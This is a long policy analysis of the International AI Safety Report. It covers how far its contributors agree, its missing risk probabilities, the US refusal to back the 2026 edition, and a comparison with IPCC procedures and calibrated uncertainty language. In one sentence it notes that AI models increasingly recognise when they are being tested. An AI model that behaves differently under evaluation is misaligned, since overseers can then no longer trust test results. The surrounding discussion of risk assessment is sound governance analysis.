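A text with more than 100 contributors and nominees from over 30 countries and organisations can give the impression of broad agreement on its core findings. Such agreement is plausible on what AI can do now. Bengio and colleagues list five things that "most experts agree" AI can do, such as holding a fluent conversation in many languages, and five that it cannot, such as working independently on a project for several days. They cite no survey for either list, so readers have to trust that "most" is accurate.

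The February 2026 report records disagreement about how much AI will speed up AI research, how many jobs it will destroy and whether its use will spread quickly. Its finding about 2030 is that progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically. Everybody could accept this finding because it excludes almost nothing.

The report's introduction acknowledges that the contributors "differ on some points" and attributes only one belief to all of them, that constructive and transparent scientific discussion of AI is necessary. People who expect loss of control by 2030 and people who dismiss the possibility could both hold that belief.

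The OECD scenarios and the Report share contributors, so the scenarios are not independent support for the Report. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine experts, of whom seven were the Report's Chair or among its 2026 senior advisers, including Stuart Russell. An eighth worked at the UK AI Security Institute, which houses most of the Report's Secretariat. The OECD team also thanks both of the Report's lead writers for their input. This cooperation probably improved both documents, but agreement between them shows little about what other experts think.

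The forecasting panel is better evidence because it is much larger, although it too shares a contributor with the Report. Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser to the Report, co-wrote the survey. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and the superforecasters expected only slightly less progress than the experts. Members of each profession disagree a great deal, but the professions agree on average, so a government can't dismiss the forecasts as the view of one profession.

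Bengio could test the claim of convergence directly by asking every contributor to anonymously accept or reject each core finding, and publishing the totals. Some findings might have nearly unanimous support.

### Numbers for capabilities but not for harm

The 2026 edition measures disagreement in a few places, nearly all of them about capabilities. Elsewhere it mostly describes disagreement, as the 2025 edition did. The calculations about capabilities are sometimes hard to follow. Bengio and colleagues write that the largest training runs could use 125 times more computation by 2030 without hitting hard limits. A few pages later they extend the recent growth of five times a year to get about 3,000 times more, and add that growth at current rates is feasible until around 2030. The main text does not explain the 24-fold gap.

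The figures for training efficiency have a similar problem. The International AI Safety Report states that, at the upper bound of current estimates, developers could reach the same capabilities with 10 to 100 times less computation by 2030. But that upper bound is a sixfold improvement each year, which would mean about 1,300 times less computation after four years. The two figures may rest on different starting points or definitions, but readers need the steps as well as the results to correct or update them.

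The executive summary covers all eight risks but doesn't give the probability of any harm. The closest it comes is a figure such as the 77% of software vulnerabilities that an AI agent found in one competition. That figure measures an ability both attackers and defenders could use. Vaishnaw notes the same weakness in his foreword, describing the world's frameworks for managing AI risk as immature, "with limited quantitative benchmarks".

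The 2026 edition would therefore give only limited help to the first imaginary ministry, which estimated the risk of loss of control from the 2025 edition. The ministry could use the METR study as a rough substitute for one of its four guesses, the 10% chance of extremely rapid progress, but it would still have to guess the other three probabilities. Using the superforecasters' 8% would lower its estimate for loss of control from 1.9% to 1.7%, while using the experts' 20% would raise it to 2.8%, the same as its revision after o3.

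The report could also have included the forecasters' estimates of harm. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about harm between 19 May and 10 June 2026, three months after the report came out, and published the answers as probabilities in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

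## The United States' refusal to back the 2026 report

When the 2026 edition came out on 3 February, Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but had declined to sign the final version. The US government gave no public reason, and the Commerce Department, which had supplied the previous American nominees, did not respond to a journalist's question about the refusal. The edition recommends no policy and gives no probability for any harm, so a government risks little by having its name in it.

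### How the United States dropped out

Saif Khan of the Commerce Department was the American panel member for the January 2025 edition. That edition was completed under Joe Biden and appeared nine days after Donald Trump returned to the presidency, so Khan's membership is not evidence of the new administration's view. Abby Warren's membership is better evidence, because she was on the July 2025 list of Bengio's panel, more than five months into Trump's term, when planning for the second edition was nearly over. The same list marks the Australian and Philippine seats as "awaiting nomination". By February 2026 both countries were back on the panel, but the American seat was no longer listed.

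American officials published no objection to the report's text, though they had read drafts and may have disliked something in it. The 2026 edition describes most companies' risk management as voluntary, which is unflattering to American companies. The 2024 rules would have let the US nominee put a dissent in a footnote. Those rules had formally lapsed, but the Commerce Department could still have published its own criticism, and a government that thought a particular finding was wrong would have had good reason to identify it.

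The refusal also fits a wider retreat from international bodies. The United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology policy chief, told the Delhi summit a few weeks later that his country totally rejected global governance of AI. Yet the United States signed that summit's declaration. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June it also signed a statement on AI and economic opportunity with 34 other countries. American officials are evidently willing to sign international texts on AI, at least when the texts are about growth.

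A third possibility is that the administration objected to the word "safety". The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* describes how the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and changed the institute's mission from advancing the science of AI safety to evaluating and enhancing American innovation. If this was the deciding reason, though, it is a little odd that Warren was still on the list in July.

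The most plausible guess, which combines the last two explanations, is that the administration did not want its name on an international document about AI safety, whatever its contents. If so, Bengio could not win its support by redrafting the report, though he could have addressed an objection to a particular finding with better evidence or different wording.

### What a government does when it backs the Report

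Bengio used the word "sign", but the UK government's published rules do not ask any government to sign or approve the report's text. The United States probably declined to be listed.

"Backing" covers several different acts, and only one of them changed between the two editions.

| Act | January 2025 edition | February 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Nominating an expert | Yes, Saif Khan | Yes, Abby Warren, on the panel in July 2025 |
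| Commenting on drafts | Presumably, through Khan | Yes, on earlier drafts |
| Appearing on the published panel list | Yes | No |
| Writing a foreword | No | No |
| Endorsing the findings | No | No |

Only Britain and the host of the next summit contribute forewords, and their ministers do not accept the findings one by one. In the 2025 edition by Bengio, the British and French ministers called the Report "a tool to inform policy on AI safety". In February 2026 the British minister Kanishka Narayan described the new edition as essential for policymakers, without mentioning any specific risk. No government has endorsed the findings as a whole, because none has been asked to, and both editions carry a disclaimer about governments' views. If backing the Report means endorsing its findings as a whole, the other 29 countries do not back it either.

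The closest thing to an endorsement is a line on the July 2025 panel list, which says that members will "share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries". That goes beyond commenting on a draft. A Commerce Department official would have found it awkward to promote findings about AI risk while her department was removing "safety" from the name of its institute. The 2026 edition describes the panel's role as technical feedback only, but the United States is no longer on the list.

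The refusal also left a gap in the record. American officials commented on the drafts, and the writers may have changed sentences in response, but the edition does not name the United States among those who commented. Readers cannot see any government's comments, but they can see which other governments had the chance to make them. If the United States had instead signed a footnote of dissent, other governments could have read its objection and replied to it.

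### Thirty countries or twenty-nine

The Report's own publicity makes the American absence easy to miss. The UK government credited the January 2025 edition to representatives of "33 countries and intergovernmental organisations", meaning 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. Without the United States, the total is 32. The Report's press release for the 2026 edition mentions "more than 30 countries and international organisations", which is accurate with or without the United States.

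Bengio and colleagues are more exact on Bengio's website, where they list 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. This matches the list in the edition, so that list is complete, although its wording ("including from") might suggest otherwise. Shortening the usual phrase to "more than 30 countries" makes it false.

### What summits did with it

Bengio's first full edition was presented at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, according to the UK government. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) reports participants from over 100 countries. According to Business Standard (2025), 58 countries signed it, along with the EU and the African Union, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The UK was funding the Report's Secretariat at the time, so a government can support the Report while rejecting the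 statement of the summit it was written for. The United States later did the reverse, backing the Delhi Declaration but not the 2026 Report.

The signatories in Paris called for urgent action on inequality and for helping developing countries build their capacity. The closest match in the January 2025 edition was a section on the gap between countries in AI research. Bengio and his writers dropped that section a year later when they narrowed the report's scope.

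The Delhi Declaration of February 2026 has wider support. Mint's *India AI Impact Summit declaration endorsed by 88 nations, global organisations* (2026) lists both the United States and China among the endorsers, and Brookings later gave the number as 91. Narayan had written in his foreword that the Report would be showcased at the summit. The declaration takes note of nine voluntary frameworks, platforms and playbooks, on subjects from retraining workers to energy-efficient data centres, but it does not mention the Report or use the words "safety" or "risk". The closest it comes to either subject is a clause on "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects". That clause would have been a natural place to cite two years of work by a panel that includes most of the larger signatories.

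Diplomats may have left the Report out to keep the United States on board, but there is no evidence that anyone asked them to. India's own priorities are enough to explain the omission. Trustworthy AI was one of the summit's seven themes, and the others included access, skills, science and economic growth.

Bengio had not expected much from the formal text. Before the summit, he told Transformer that he did not foresee treaties, and that international coordination could be informal and such events could help it. Informal influence is harder to trace than citations, but there are some signs of it.

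### What governments use it for

The clearest legal use of the Report is in the United States. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most advanced models, requires public reporting of incidents in four categories of risk. Tanner and colleagues write that these provisions draw on both the Report and California's own report on frontier AI, but do not specify what legislators took from each. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so a law partly based on the Report covers several major US companies. But the legislature passed SB 53 in September 2025, when only the 2024 and 2025 texts, whose panels included Americans, were available. The law therefore does not show whether American legislators will still use the Report now that Washington has withdrawn its support.

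Officials in California and New York have since coordinated on what counts as an AI incident, because figures collected under different definitions would be hard to compare. A shared definition is a small part of a common method, and the two states are working on it without a treaty.

China has stayed on the panel and signed the Delhi Declaration, and in July 2026 a Chinese state research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating AI models. Tanner and colleagues summarise a Brookings discussion held that month under a rule that keeps speakers anonymous. Participants said that the Report's three groups of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law and are driving work to track those risks. This would be the most important use of the Report anywhere, since China is the second-largest AI power. But the evidence is second-hand, and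 Tanner and colleagues name neither the speakers nor the law. Misuse and malfunction are also fairly obvious headings that Chinese officials could have chosen on their own.

Even if China did adopt the categories, Chinese officials may not share the Report's concern about the most severe risks. Participants disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before seeing evidence of AI that matches people in all areas.

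On its page about the 2026 edition of the Report, by Bengio and colleagues, the Australian government lists the possible paths to 2030 and concludes that developers, researchers and policymakers need to adopt appropriate risk management practices. The edition itself does not recommend this. The government drew its own conclusion from the uncertainty the scientists described, as the Report's founders intended.

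There is much less evidence that developing countries use the Report. Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and others nominate panel members, and the UK government published the executive summary of the 2025 edition in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. India's minister wrote in his foreword that the Report is intended to help shape national strategies, but that is a stated aim, not evidence that it has done so yet.

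Their governments may have other priorities. Before the UN's first global dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in July 2026, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group that ranked building capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. That ranking includes rich governments, but it suggests why a ministry with few AI specialists might set aside a 220-page review of frontier risks. Several participants in the Brookings discussion also described the Geneva meeting as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance, which suggests they did not think the Advisory Panel had already given them one.

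So far, governments have taken categories and reasons for action from the Report. The Brookings participants thought that different international forums were converging on the same list of risks, partly because of the Report and its UN counterpart. A shared list is useful, and a common method would have to start with one. But none of these examples involves deciding how large a risk is.

### How much the refusal matters

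On one view, the loss of American backing is symbolic, because the science in the report would be the same with it. The quality of a study of how often safeguards fail, for example, doesn't depend on whether the Commerce Department backs the report. American academics still helped write the 2026 edition, several leading American companies reviewed the draft, and American officials sent comments.

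The opposing argument is that if a shared evidence base is one that states can argue from when they disagree, the report is hard to call shared without the backing of the state that hosts most of the leading developers. The UN Panel's preliminary report, as Tanner and colleagues summarise it, puts the American share of computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at roughly 75%, and China's at 15%. A British official who wants the United States to restrict a dangerous model can no longer point out that an American official reviewed the evidence, although this was never a strong argument, since the nominee had not endorsed anything.

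The United States has also been building its own evidence. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024. An executive order in June set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to models before release, and a classified process for deciding which models the scheme covers. xAI is not among the company reviewers of either full edition of the Report, so Washington has an arrangement with at least one leading developer that Bengio's writers lack.

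These agreements could produce the best information available about new models, but much of it may stay secret. The Report was not receiving such information before the refusal either. It draws on published research, and Khan's place on the panel did not oblige the United States to contribute test results. With the refusal, Bengio lost a contact inside the department that runs the tests, who might one day have helped to get some of the results published.

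The refusal does little damage to a summary of research, but it is much more serious for any plan to estimate risks jointly. States could write definitions and calculation steps without the United States, but many of the inputs would come from American companies and American tests. An estimate that the American government did not accept would also do little to persuade it to act. Other governments have reason to worry about their dependence on American decisions. Tanner and colleagues report that after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, many of its partners in a technology supply-chain initiative wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models.

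The third edition should show which view is closer to the truth. If the loss is symbolic, American companies will keep reviewing drafts, American scientists will keep writing them, and the Report will cite CAISI's published results. American agencies might even adopt the Report's definitions without asking for a place on the list. If the loss is substantial, other governments will follow the United States off the panel, or CAISI will define terms such as "novice" in its own way, so that its results can't be compared with the Report's. An equally strong sign of substantial loss would be American officials dismissing findings because their country took no part.

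The panel list in that edition would also help explain the refusal. The Commerce Department now tests frontier models for dangers, so distaste for AI safety is a weaker explanation than it was in February. If the department keeps testing and still declines to be listed, it more likely objects to assessing the risks together with other states.

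## How the climate panel reaches consensus and grades uncertainty

According to Reuters' *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), the United States also left the IPCC, the climate panel that inspired the Report, in January 2026. It had been the panel's biggest funder.

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. Its authors summarise published research and should stay neutral on policy. The same rules apply to Bengio's writers on the International AI Safety Report. However, the IPCC's member governments also approve its summaries line by line, and its authors grade uncertainty on fixed scales. The Report uses neither practice, but both matter to anyone who hopes that states could one day estimate AI risks together.

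### From outline to approved summary

Under IPCC procedures (IPCC, 2013), a report begins with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. The member governments then decide whether to commission the report, and agree on its scope, outline, schedule and budget. They can therefore exclude a subject before the writing begins. By contrast, the Chair of the AI Report decides its scope.

Governments and observer organisations then nominate experts as authors. The elected scientists who lead each of the three working groups choose among them, though they may also pick people known from their publications. The working groups cover the physical science, the effects of climate change, and ways to limit it. Their author teams should reflect the range of scientific views and normally include at least two people from developing countries. Reuters found that just over half of the lead authors and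 editors for the next assessment come from developing economies or economies in transition. The AI Report's writers come from a much narrower range of countries.

Outside experts normally have eight weeks to comment on the authors' first draft. Experts and governments then review a second draft together for at least eight weeks, and each government sends a single set of comments. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who did not write it and who help to make sure the draft is balanced. Afterwards the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies. Outsiders can therefore see which changes a government such as Saudi Arabia requested and whether the authors made them, which is not possible for the AI Report.

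After governments comment once more on the summary for policymakers, their delegates meet to approve it line by line. The authors advise them on whether each new wording still agrees with the chapters. The chapters go through a lighter process that the IPCC calls acceptance. Governments confirm that the text gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view, but do not negotiate its sentences, and the lead authors remain responsible for the content.

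Line-by-line approval is slow. For the synthesis report, which combines a whole cycle's findings, the procedures allow five to seven working days for a summary of 5 to 10 pages and a longer text of 30 to 50 pages. Even at two pages a day, delegates would need 110 working days to approve all 220 pages of the 2026 AI edition, so an "IPCC for AI" would almost certainly also approve only a summary line by line.

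The rounds of review do not catch every error. One 938-page volume of the 2007 assessment contained a badly supported date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers. In January 2010, the IPCC's leaders admitted that its standards of evidence had not been applied properly. Jim Skea, the IPCC's current chair, recounts in *Aspiring to consensus* (2025) that an outside review followed and that the IPCC adopted a procedure for correcting errors and a policy on conflicts of interest.

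### What happens to an objection

Under the governing principles of the IPCC (2013), governments must make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, the report must explain the differing views and, on request, record them. Authors must likewise describe scientific views that have significant support, even if these differ from the consensus.

Skea gives examples of governments' objections. A 2007 summary stated that nuclear power could supply 18% of the world's electricity in 2030 at a certain carbon price, with safety, waste and weapons proliferation as constraints. A footnote records that Austria "could not agree with this statement". In another footnote, Tuvalu objected to the phrase "low costs" for forest projects and cited a page of the full report stating that costs rise significantly once other uses of the land are counted. Tuvalu's note is much more useful, since a reader can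 look up the page and decide who is right.

Line-by-line approval makes a summary harder for governments to disown than the AI Report, but they can still distance themselves from a text they have just approved. In 2018, when the IPCC completed its special report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States said that its approval of the summary did not mean it endorsed all the findings. It complained that the authors had revised parts of the report after the last full review, using newer studies. Saudi Arabia objected that the report discussed national climate pledges, which it said governments had agreed to leave out of the outline.

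Suppose the IPCC's delegates had to agree on the disputed sentence from the AI Report's imaginary panel meeting, that AI systems could escape human control within ten years. No chair could settle the wording alone, so the delegates would keep negotiating until they had a sentence everyone could tolerate, or until one state settled for a footnote recording its objection. Far more governments would support the result, but it could easily be as uninformative as "experts disagree".

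### The length of a cycle

The IPCC works in cycles of five to seven years. The current cycle, its seventh, began in July 2023, and its synthesis report is planned for the second half of 2029, according to EnviroNews Nigeria.

Shorter reports on a single subject can also take years. According to the IPCC, governments agreed on the outline of a special report on cities in mid-2024, and approval is due in March 2027, about two years and eight months later. The expert review of the first draft ran until mid-December 2025, according to the draft record of a session in Lima (IPCC, 2026). The review of the second draft closed in early July 2026, according to PINA, a Pacific news service.

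Governments can also hold up the panel's timetable. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that in October 2026 they failed for the sixth time to agree on when to publish this cycle's three main reports. One group wants all three published in time for the UN's review of climate action in late 2028, while others, including India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, want at least one published later. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, told Reuters that governments used to approve such timetables in "a matter of minutes".

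Joyce Kimutai, who represents Kenya at the IPCC, argues that a fast process "wouldn't be inclusive", because scientists in poorer countries struggle to publish in time and to take leave for unpaid work. Others suspect some governments of stalling so that the evidence arrives after the negotiations. Both may be right, since a government can sincerely worry about inclusion and also welcome the delay.

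Governments also left the budget unsettled in October. In early December they agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off talks on the AR7 timetable until a meeting in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Vautard called the IPCC's announcement "optimistic" and said work could continue only under very difficult conditions.

AI could not wait for such a process, since findings about agents already go badly out of date between the Report's annual editions.

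### Confidence and likelihood

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the IPCC's calibrated language, which gives authors two scales of words for certainty, each word with a fixed meaning.

*Confidence* expresses how well founded a finding is. Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Several independent lines of good evidence that point the same way count as robust. They then rate the agreement as low, medium or high, and use the two ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. The guidance gives no formula for this step, but confidence should increase with stronger evidence and greater agreement. Confidence is not a probability, so "high confidence" does not mean 80% or any other number.

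*Likelihood* expresses the probability of an event or outcome. Authors may estimate it from statistics, models or expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting experts' probability judgements. Each likelihood term covers a fixed range of probabilities.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
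| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely". Authors may add a few terms, such as "extremely likely" for 95–100%. They may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. When they know enough to give an exact range, such as 90–95%, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that they use the numbers instead of the words.

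The ratings authors can use depend on how much they know. If they barely understand what drives a quantity, they should report only the ratings for evidence and agreement. If they know the direction of a change or its rough size, they can add a level of confidence. If they can give a range or a probability, they can also state a likelihood, though they should normally have high confidence in the analysis behind it. Authors must also write a "traceable account" in the chapter of how they got from the evidence to the rating.

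In the guidance, Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest that each author write down a personal estimate before the discussion starts, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. This is good advice, and following it would take the Report's writing group an hour or so.

The system has flaws. Skea himself mocks a sentence in the 2014 synthesis report about emission paths that are "at least about as likely as not" to keep warming below 2°C. Author teams have also differed in how they combined the two scales. Dethier (2023) points out in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* that the IPCC uses two rival schools of statistics to calculate its likelihoods, and concludes that the likelihood terms express only how compatible the evidence is with a claim. If he is right, two findings marked "likely" may not be comparable. Calibrated language standardises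 the labels for probabilities but leaves the calculation to each team.

### One sentence of the AI Report in this language

Bengio and colleagues wrote in the summary of the February 2026 edition that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks", meaning loss of control, and are "improving in relevant areas". An IPCC author might turn this into two findings:

> General-purpose AI systems released before December 2025 lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control (medium evidence, high agreement; medium confidence). Whether systems released by 2030 will have these capabilities is uncertain (limited evidence, low agreement).

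These ratings are guesses, because the published sentence does not give the information needed to assign them. Rating the evidence would require a list of the capabilities needed for loss of control and how much of each is enough, as well as a record of which tests looked for them, in which models, and whether anyone other than the developer ran the tests. The edition also warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which is a reason not to call the evidence robust. The "high agreement" rating is based on the broad agreement reported in the 2025 edition, but neither edition counted how many experts agreed.

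The year 2030 is also an addition, because the original gives no time period and no author could assign a likelihood without one. Even with a date, the second finding has no likelihood, because the IPCC's rules don't support one when agreement is low and evidence is limited. To replace "is uncertain" with "is unlikely", the writers would need a model of how the capabilities develop or a formal survey of experts.

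The rewritten version still helps because readers can see that the first finding is much better supported than the second. It would also have given experts a specific rating to argue about after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

For the worst risks, though, the scale is too coarse at the low end. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers both 0.9% and one in a million, which differ by a factor of 9,000. The difference hardly matters for a heatwave, but it determines whether a government should spend billions on preventing an event that could kill a large part of humanity. The two imaginary ministries that put the risk of loss of control at 1.9% and 23% could both call it "unlikely" and appear to agree.

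### How readers understand the words

David Budescu, a psychologist at Fordham University, and his colleagues have tested whether the public reads these words as the IPCC intends. Their largest experiment, published in *Nature Climate Change* in April 2014, covered 24 countries and 17 languages, and Verma, Howgego and Padma put the number of participants at more than 10,000. Participants read sentences from IPCC reports and gave the probability they thought each one conveyed. Some saw only the IPCC's words, while others also saw the numerical range beside them.

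One IPCC sentence stated that heatwaves and heavy rainfall would "very likely" become more frequent. The IPCC uses that phrase for probabilities above 90%, but according to Fordham University, the vast majority of people took it to mean around 70%. People also thought unlikely events were more probable than the IPCC meant, so in both cases their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

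FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that 27% of interpretations matched the IPCC's definitions across all the phrases, and that adding the numbers raised this to 40%. The numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme words, but most interpretations overall were still wrong even with the numbers.

The results matched those of Budescu's earlier experiments in the United States, where readers' interpretations also varied with their political ideology and their views on climate change. Apparently, people who distrust a message can interpret a vague word to fit their doubts. In experiments with British and Chinese readers, the Chinese readers' interpretations were further from the IPCC's definitions and varied more, which is a concern for a text that diplomats will read in translation. Juanchich (2020) notes that some people take "unlikely" to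 mean 5% and others 50%.

Words for low probabilities may do other damage. *How the UN's language around climate change risks is 'eroding' public trust* (2025) describes a University of Essex survey of more than 4,000 UK residents, also published in *Nature Climate Change*. The survey found that some of the IPCC's terms make people think scientists are divided or the predictions implausible.

Most of these participants were members of the public, whereas a ministry's analysts would presumably look up the table. Ministers and journalists may not, and the Report's readers have no such table. A future edition should print a number beside every likelihood word, which would also reveal any disagreement among the writers about what the word means.

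### Sea level in the 2007 assessment

The 2007 assessment shows how a careful consensus can hide a large risk. Its summary projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 cm by 2100. The range covered the expansion of warming water, melting glaciers and the slow response of the ice sheets in Greenland and Antarctica, but not the chance that the ice sheets would start sliding into the ocean much faster.

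RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists, broke down the panel's sea level projection for the hottest scenario. The central estimates were 28 cm from expanding water and 12 cm from glaciers, minus 3 cm for the ice sheets, because extra snow in Antarctica would outweigh melting in Greenland. The total is 37 cm. Satellite and other observations suggested that faster ice flow had added 0 to 0.7 mm a year from 1993 to 2003. The panel had no model of this process that it trusted, so it assumed the rate would continue. Over a century that adds 0 to 7 cm, with a midpoint of 3.5 cm, and brings the total to about 40 cm.

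The estimate depends on that assumption. If the flow had sped up steadily to ten times its speed by the end of the century, it would have added about 19 cm rather than 3.5 cm. This is only an illustration, since nobody knew the right figure, but the West Antarctic ice sheet alone holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres.

Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, blamed the drive for agreement for how the panel's 2007 summary presented sea-level rise. The summary mentioned that the ice sheets might contribute more, but its projected range was narrower than in the 2001 assessment and had a lower upper end. In their view, officials and scientists alike fix on whatever numbers a summary contains, and the warnings in the chapters are cryptic or get lost. In long excerpts published by Grist, they respond to the defence that no adequate model existed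 by arguing that the panel could have extrapolated from observations or asked experts for their judgement in a structured way.

*On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012) recounts that in 2001 the IPCC's authors considered the West Antarctic ice sheet stable until 2100. By 2007 they had seen parts of it losing ice quickly and declined to estimate its long-term contribution to sea level rise. The published range had therefore narrowed even though they had become less certain.

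*A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008) summarises a letter to *Science* that accused Oppenheimer and colleagues of several misleading statements, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. The IPCC had stated openly that its range excluded faster ice flow, and inventing a number for a process it could not model would have been hard to defend. Oppenheimer and colleagues make a stronger case about the effect of the omission than about its cause, because a planner who built a sea wall for 59 cm of sea-level rise would have too little protection whatever the reason for the omission.

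Hansen (2007), a climate scientist who had long warned about the ice sheets, thought scientists' habits were the problem. He argued that caution is usually a virtue in research, but that too much of it could "lock in future disasters" when an ice sheet is unstable.

Oppenheimer and colleagues also found a precedent in research on the ozone layer. From 1974, scientists projected ozone loss with models of reactions between gases. Nearly all the models left out reactions on the surfaces of particles, which most researchers had discounted. Those reactions turned out to explain the hole over Antarctica that other scientists reported in 1985. Some scientists had worried about the surface reactions, but the assessments had mostly played down the uncertainty.

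### Low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes

The 2010 guidance addressed part of the criticism. Mastrandrea and colleagues noted that risk depends on both probability and consequences, and encouraged authors to describe the extremes of the distribution, in numbers where possible and in words otherwise. They also suggested that authors rate a cause and its effect separately. For example, a team might have low confidence that an ice sheet will collapse but high confidence in what would follow if it did.

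The 2013 assessment included an estimate for faster ice flow. Its likely range for sea level rise by 2100 under the highest emissions was 52 to 98 cm, and it added that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could push the rise several tenths of a metre higher. The 2021 assessment gave a likely range of 63 to 101 cm for very high emissions, and its summary warned separately, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres "cannot be ruled out". The scenarios and starting dates differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a planner who needs a worst case can now find one in the summary, and it is more than three times the upper end of the 2007 range.

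For catastrophic AI risk, the most useful part of this history is the separate figure for the extreme case. The 2021 report kept this figure, 2 metres, out of the main range, which would have been useless if it had covered every conceivable disaster, and marked it as low-confidence. The rule that likelihoods normally require high confidence would have excluded the figure, but the report included it as an outcome without a probability, and governments approved it.

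The Report has a weakness similar to that of the 2007 summary, since it gives numbers for capabilities but describes the gravest risks only in words. An official in a hurry will plan around the numbers. If the ice sheets are a guide, the Report's summary should describe a severe but specific scenario and its consequences, with a frank rating of the evidence, even if nobody can agree on the scenario's probability.

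One objection is that journalists will report a frightening figure without mentioning its low confidence, and sceptical governments will accuse the scientists of alarmism. At the IPCC, those governments also have to approve the sentence containing the figure. But the evidence dilemma applies here too, because scientists who wait until they can model a catastrophe properly may learn how it works by watching it happen, as they did with the ozone hole.

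### An IPCC for AI

In October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called for an AI equivalent of the IPCC in the *Financial Times*. They and several others proposed an International Panel on AI Safety, an independent body of experts that would regularly assess what AI can do, what risks it poses and when new capabilities might arrive. Like the IPCC, it would not do basic research. Suleyman was running an AI company, so he had an interest in how governments understood the risks. The proposal went further than the mandate Bengio received, because the panel's experts would make predictions.

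The best argument for copying the IPCC is the authority of its findings. *Weltklimarat kann weiterarbeiten*, a report by the Swiss news agency AWP, states that once governments have approved the findings, all governments recognise them as the factual basis for negotiation. The IPCC's assessments have informed every major UN climate agreement for three decades, and international courts have cited them. No summit has made comparable use of the AI Report.

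Repeated assessments add to this authority. In 1995 the IPCC concluded that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible human influence" on the climate. By 2007 it had very high confidence that the net effect of human activities since 1750 had been warming, and its Sixth Assessment Report called the human influence "unequivocal". Governments had approved each finding, so a state that wanted to dispute the latest had to explain why it had accepted the earlier ones. An AI body that used the same scale in each report could similarly show whether experts were becoming more or less worried about loss of control.

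The deadlock over the seventh assessment is the best argument against having governments approve an AI report in the same way. When governments decide by consensus, a few of them can hold up the process, and they would have strong motives to do so over AI, because the states with the most to hide also have the most advanced systems. Climate scientists can measure temperatures without asking a company for permission, but a handful of companies and security services hold much of the important evidence about AI, and government approval would not get it released.

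Oppenheimer and colleagues described another problem, the pull towards the expected outcome. With the general science settled, they thought a full exploration of uncertainty mattered more than consensus. They proposed short reports on particular dangers by small groups, "perhaps even by competing teams of experts", rather than more approval by more governments. Full assessments might then appear no more than once a decade. The Report's Key Updates are short and focused, but a single team writes them all, so a mistaken assumption about AI could affect the whole series, as the ice-flow assumption affected the 2007 range.

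The IPCC's history suggests that the choice between a scientist-led and a government-led panel does not have to be permanent. From 1986 to 1990, the seven-member Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, sponsored by three bodies, advised on the climate before and alongside the IPCC. Skea cites the researcher Shardul Agrawala's conclusion that a panel's size and audience must match the complexity of the problem. A group led by scientists can start quickly, and governments can take over once they need findings that bind them in negotiations. Bengio's Report resembles the earlier stage, but it has far more contributors and a 30-country panel behind it.

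I would keep the two functions apart for now, because the IPCC's approval procedure protects findings that change slowly, and the facts about AI change quickly. Calibrated language, published review comments and a separate account of the worst cases don't require government approval, so Bengio could adopt them in the next edition.

The IPCC came closest to a common method through its Task Force on National Greenhouse Gas Inventories, not through the assessments that people who call for an IPCC for AI usually have in mind. The Task Force writes methodology reports, which give governments practical guidelines for counting their own emissions, on a separate track from the working groups' assessments. That track can stall too. In May 2025 Skea reported that governments had not agreed even on the outline of a methodology for carbon removal and storage, and they settled its content only in October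 that year.

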